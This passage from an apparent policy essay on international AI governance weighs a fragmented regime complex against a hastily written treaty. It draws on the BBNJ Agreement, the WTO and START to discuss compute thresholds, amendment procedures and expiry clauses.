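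Events since 2024 fit this forecast. Governments have created a scientific panel, a discussion forum and one European-led convention. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds "no appetite" for a body as elaborate as the IAEA. It notes that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention an agency, despite the Secretary-General's early enthusiasm for one.

Klein and Patrick also warn that efforts can overlap or leave gaps, and that governments can start a rival to a forum they dislike. They cite cyberspace, where the major powers never agreed on basic principles, as a cautionary example.

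The bodies in the regime complex at sea protected some sites years before the BBNJ Agreement was ready, but the agreement's not-undermine rule then limited what it could do to them. An AI regime complex could limit a later treaty in the same way. Governments set up such bodies now because they are quick to create, but by the time a treaty conference opened, the bodies would have staff, members and mandates to defend.

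That outcome is not inevitable. Cihon and colleagues note that the postwar tariff agreement and many regional trade deals came together in the WTO, though it took decades. Governments could also write into the founding documents of new AI bodies that a later treaty may take over their work. Such a clause would be easy to add while the bodies are new, but difficult once they had something to lose.

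### The price of a hasty text

Moving quickly also has risks. Villalobos and Maas warn that a single treaty written under pressure could lock in the rules on AI for decades, because governments rarely manage to amend a treaty with many members. Cihon and colleagues call a badly designed central body "a fate worse than fragmentation", partly because it would stand in the way of a better one.

This could happen with limits on computation, for example. Algorithms keep improving, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year, and a fixed limit grows weaker. Governments also do not know where to set a limit. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, the amount of computation at which regulation would begin ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. One proposal would have the parties review the figure every year. Lennart Heim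 and Leonie Koessler, who study computing limits, suggest reviewing it as often as every couple of months.

The BBNJ Agreement's procedures could not keep up with that. With annual meetings and a 180-day wait before changes to an annex apply, a number that became outdated just after one meeting would stay in force for about 18 months. An AI treaty would need to let a smaller body change its limits between meetings, as Scher and colleagues intend their council to do. Governments would then be accepting future rules they had not seen, which could make them slower to join.

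Another safeguard is an expiry date. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START as perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on AI. That treaty was to last 15 years, with five-year extensions, and either side could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The Soviet Union collapsed soon after the signing, and Russia and the United States later replaced the treaty with new ones. An expiry date can make a hurried agreement easier to accept because no government commits itself permanently. But it also allows a government that regrets a useful limit to let it lapse.
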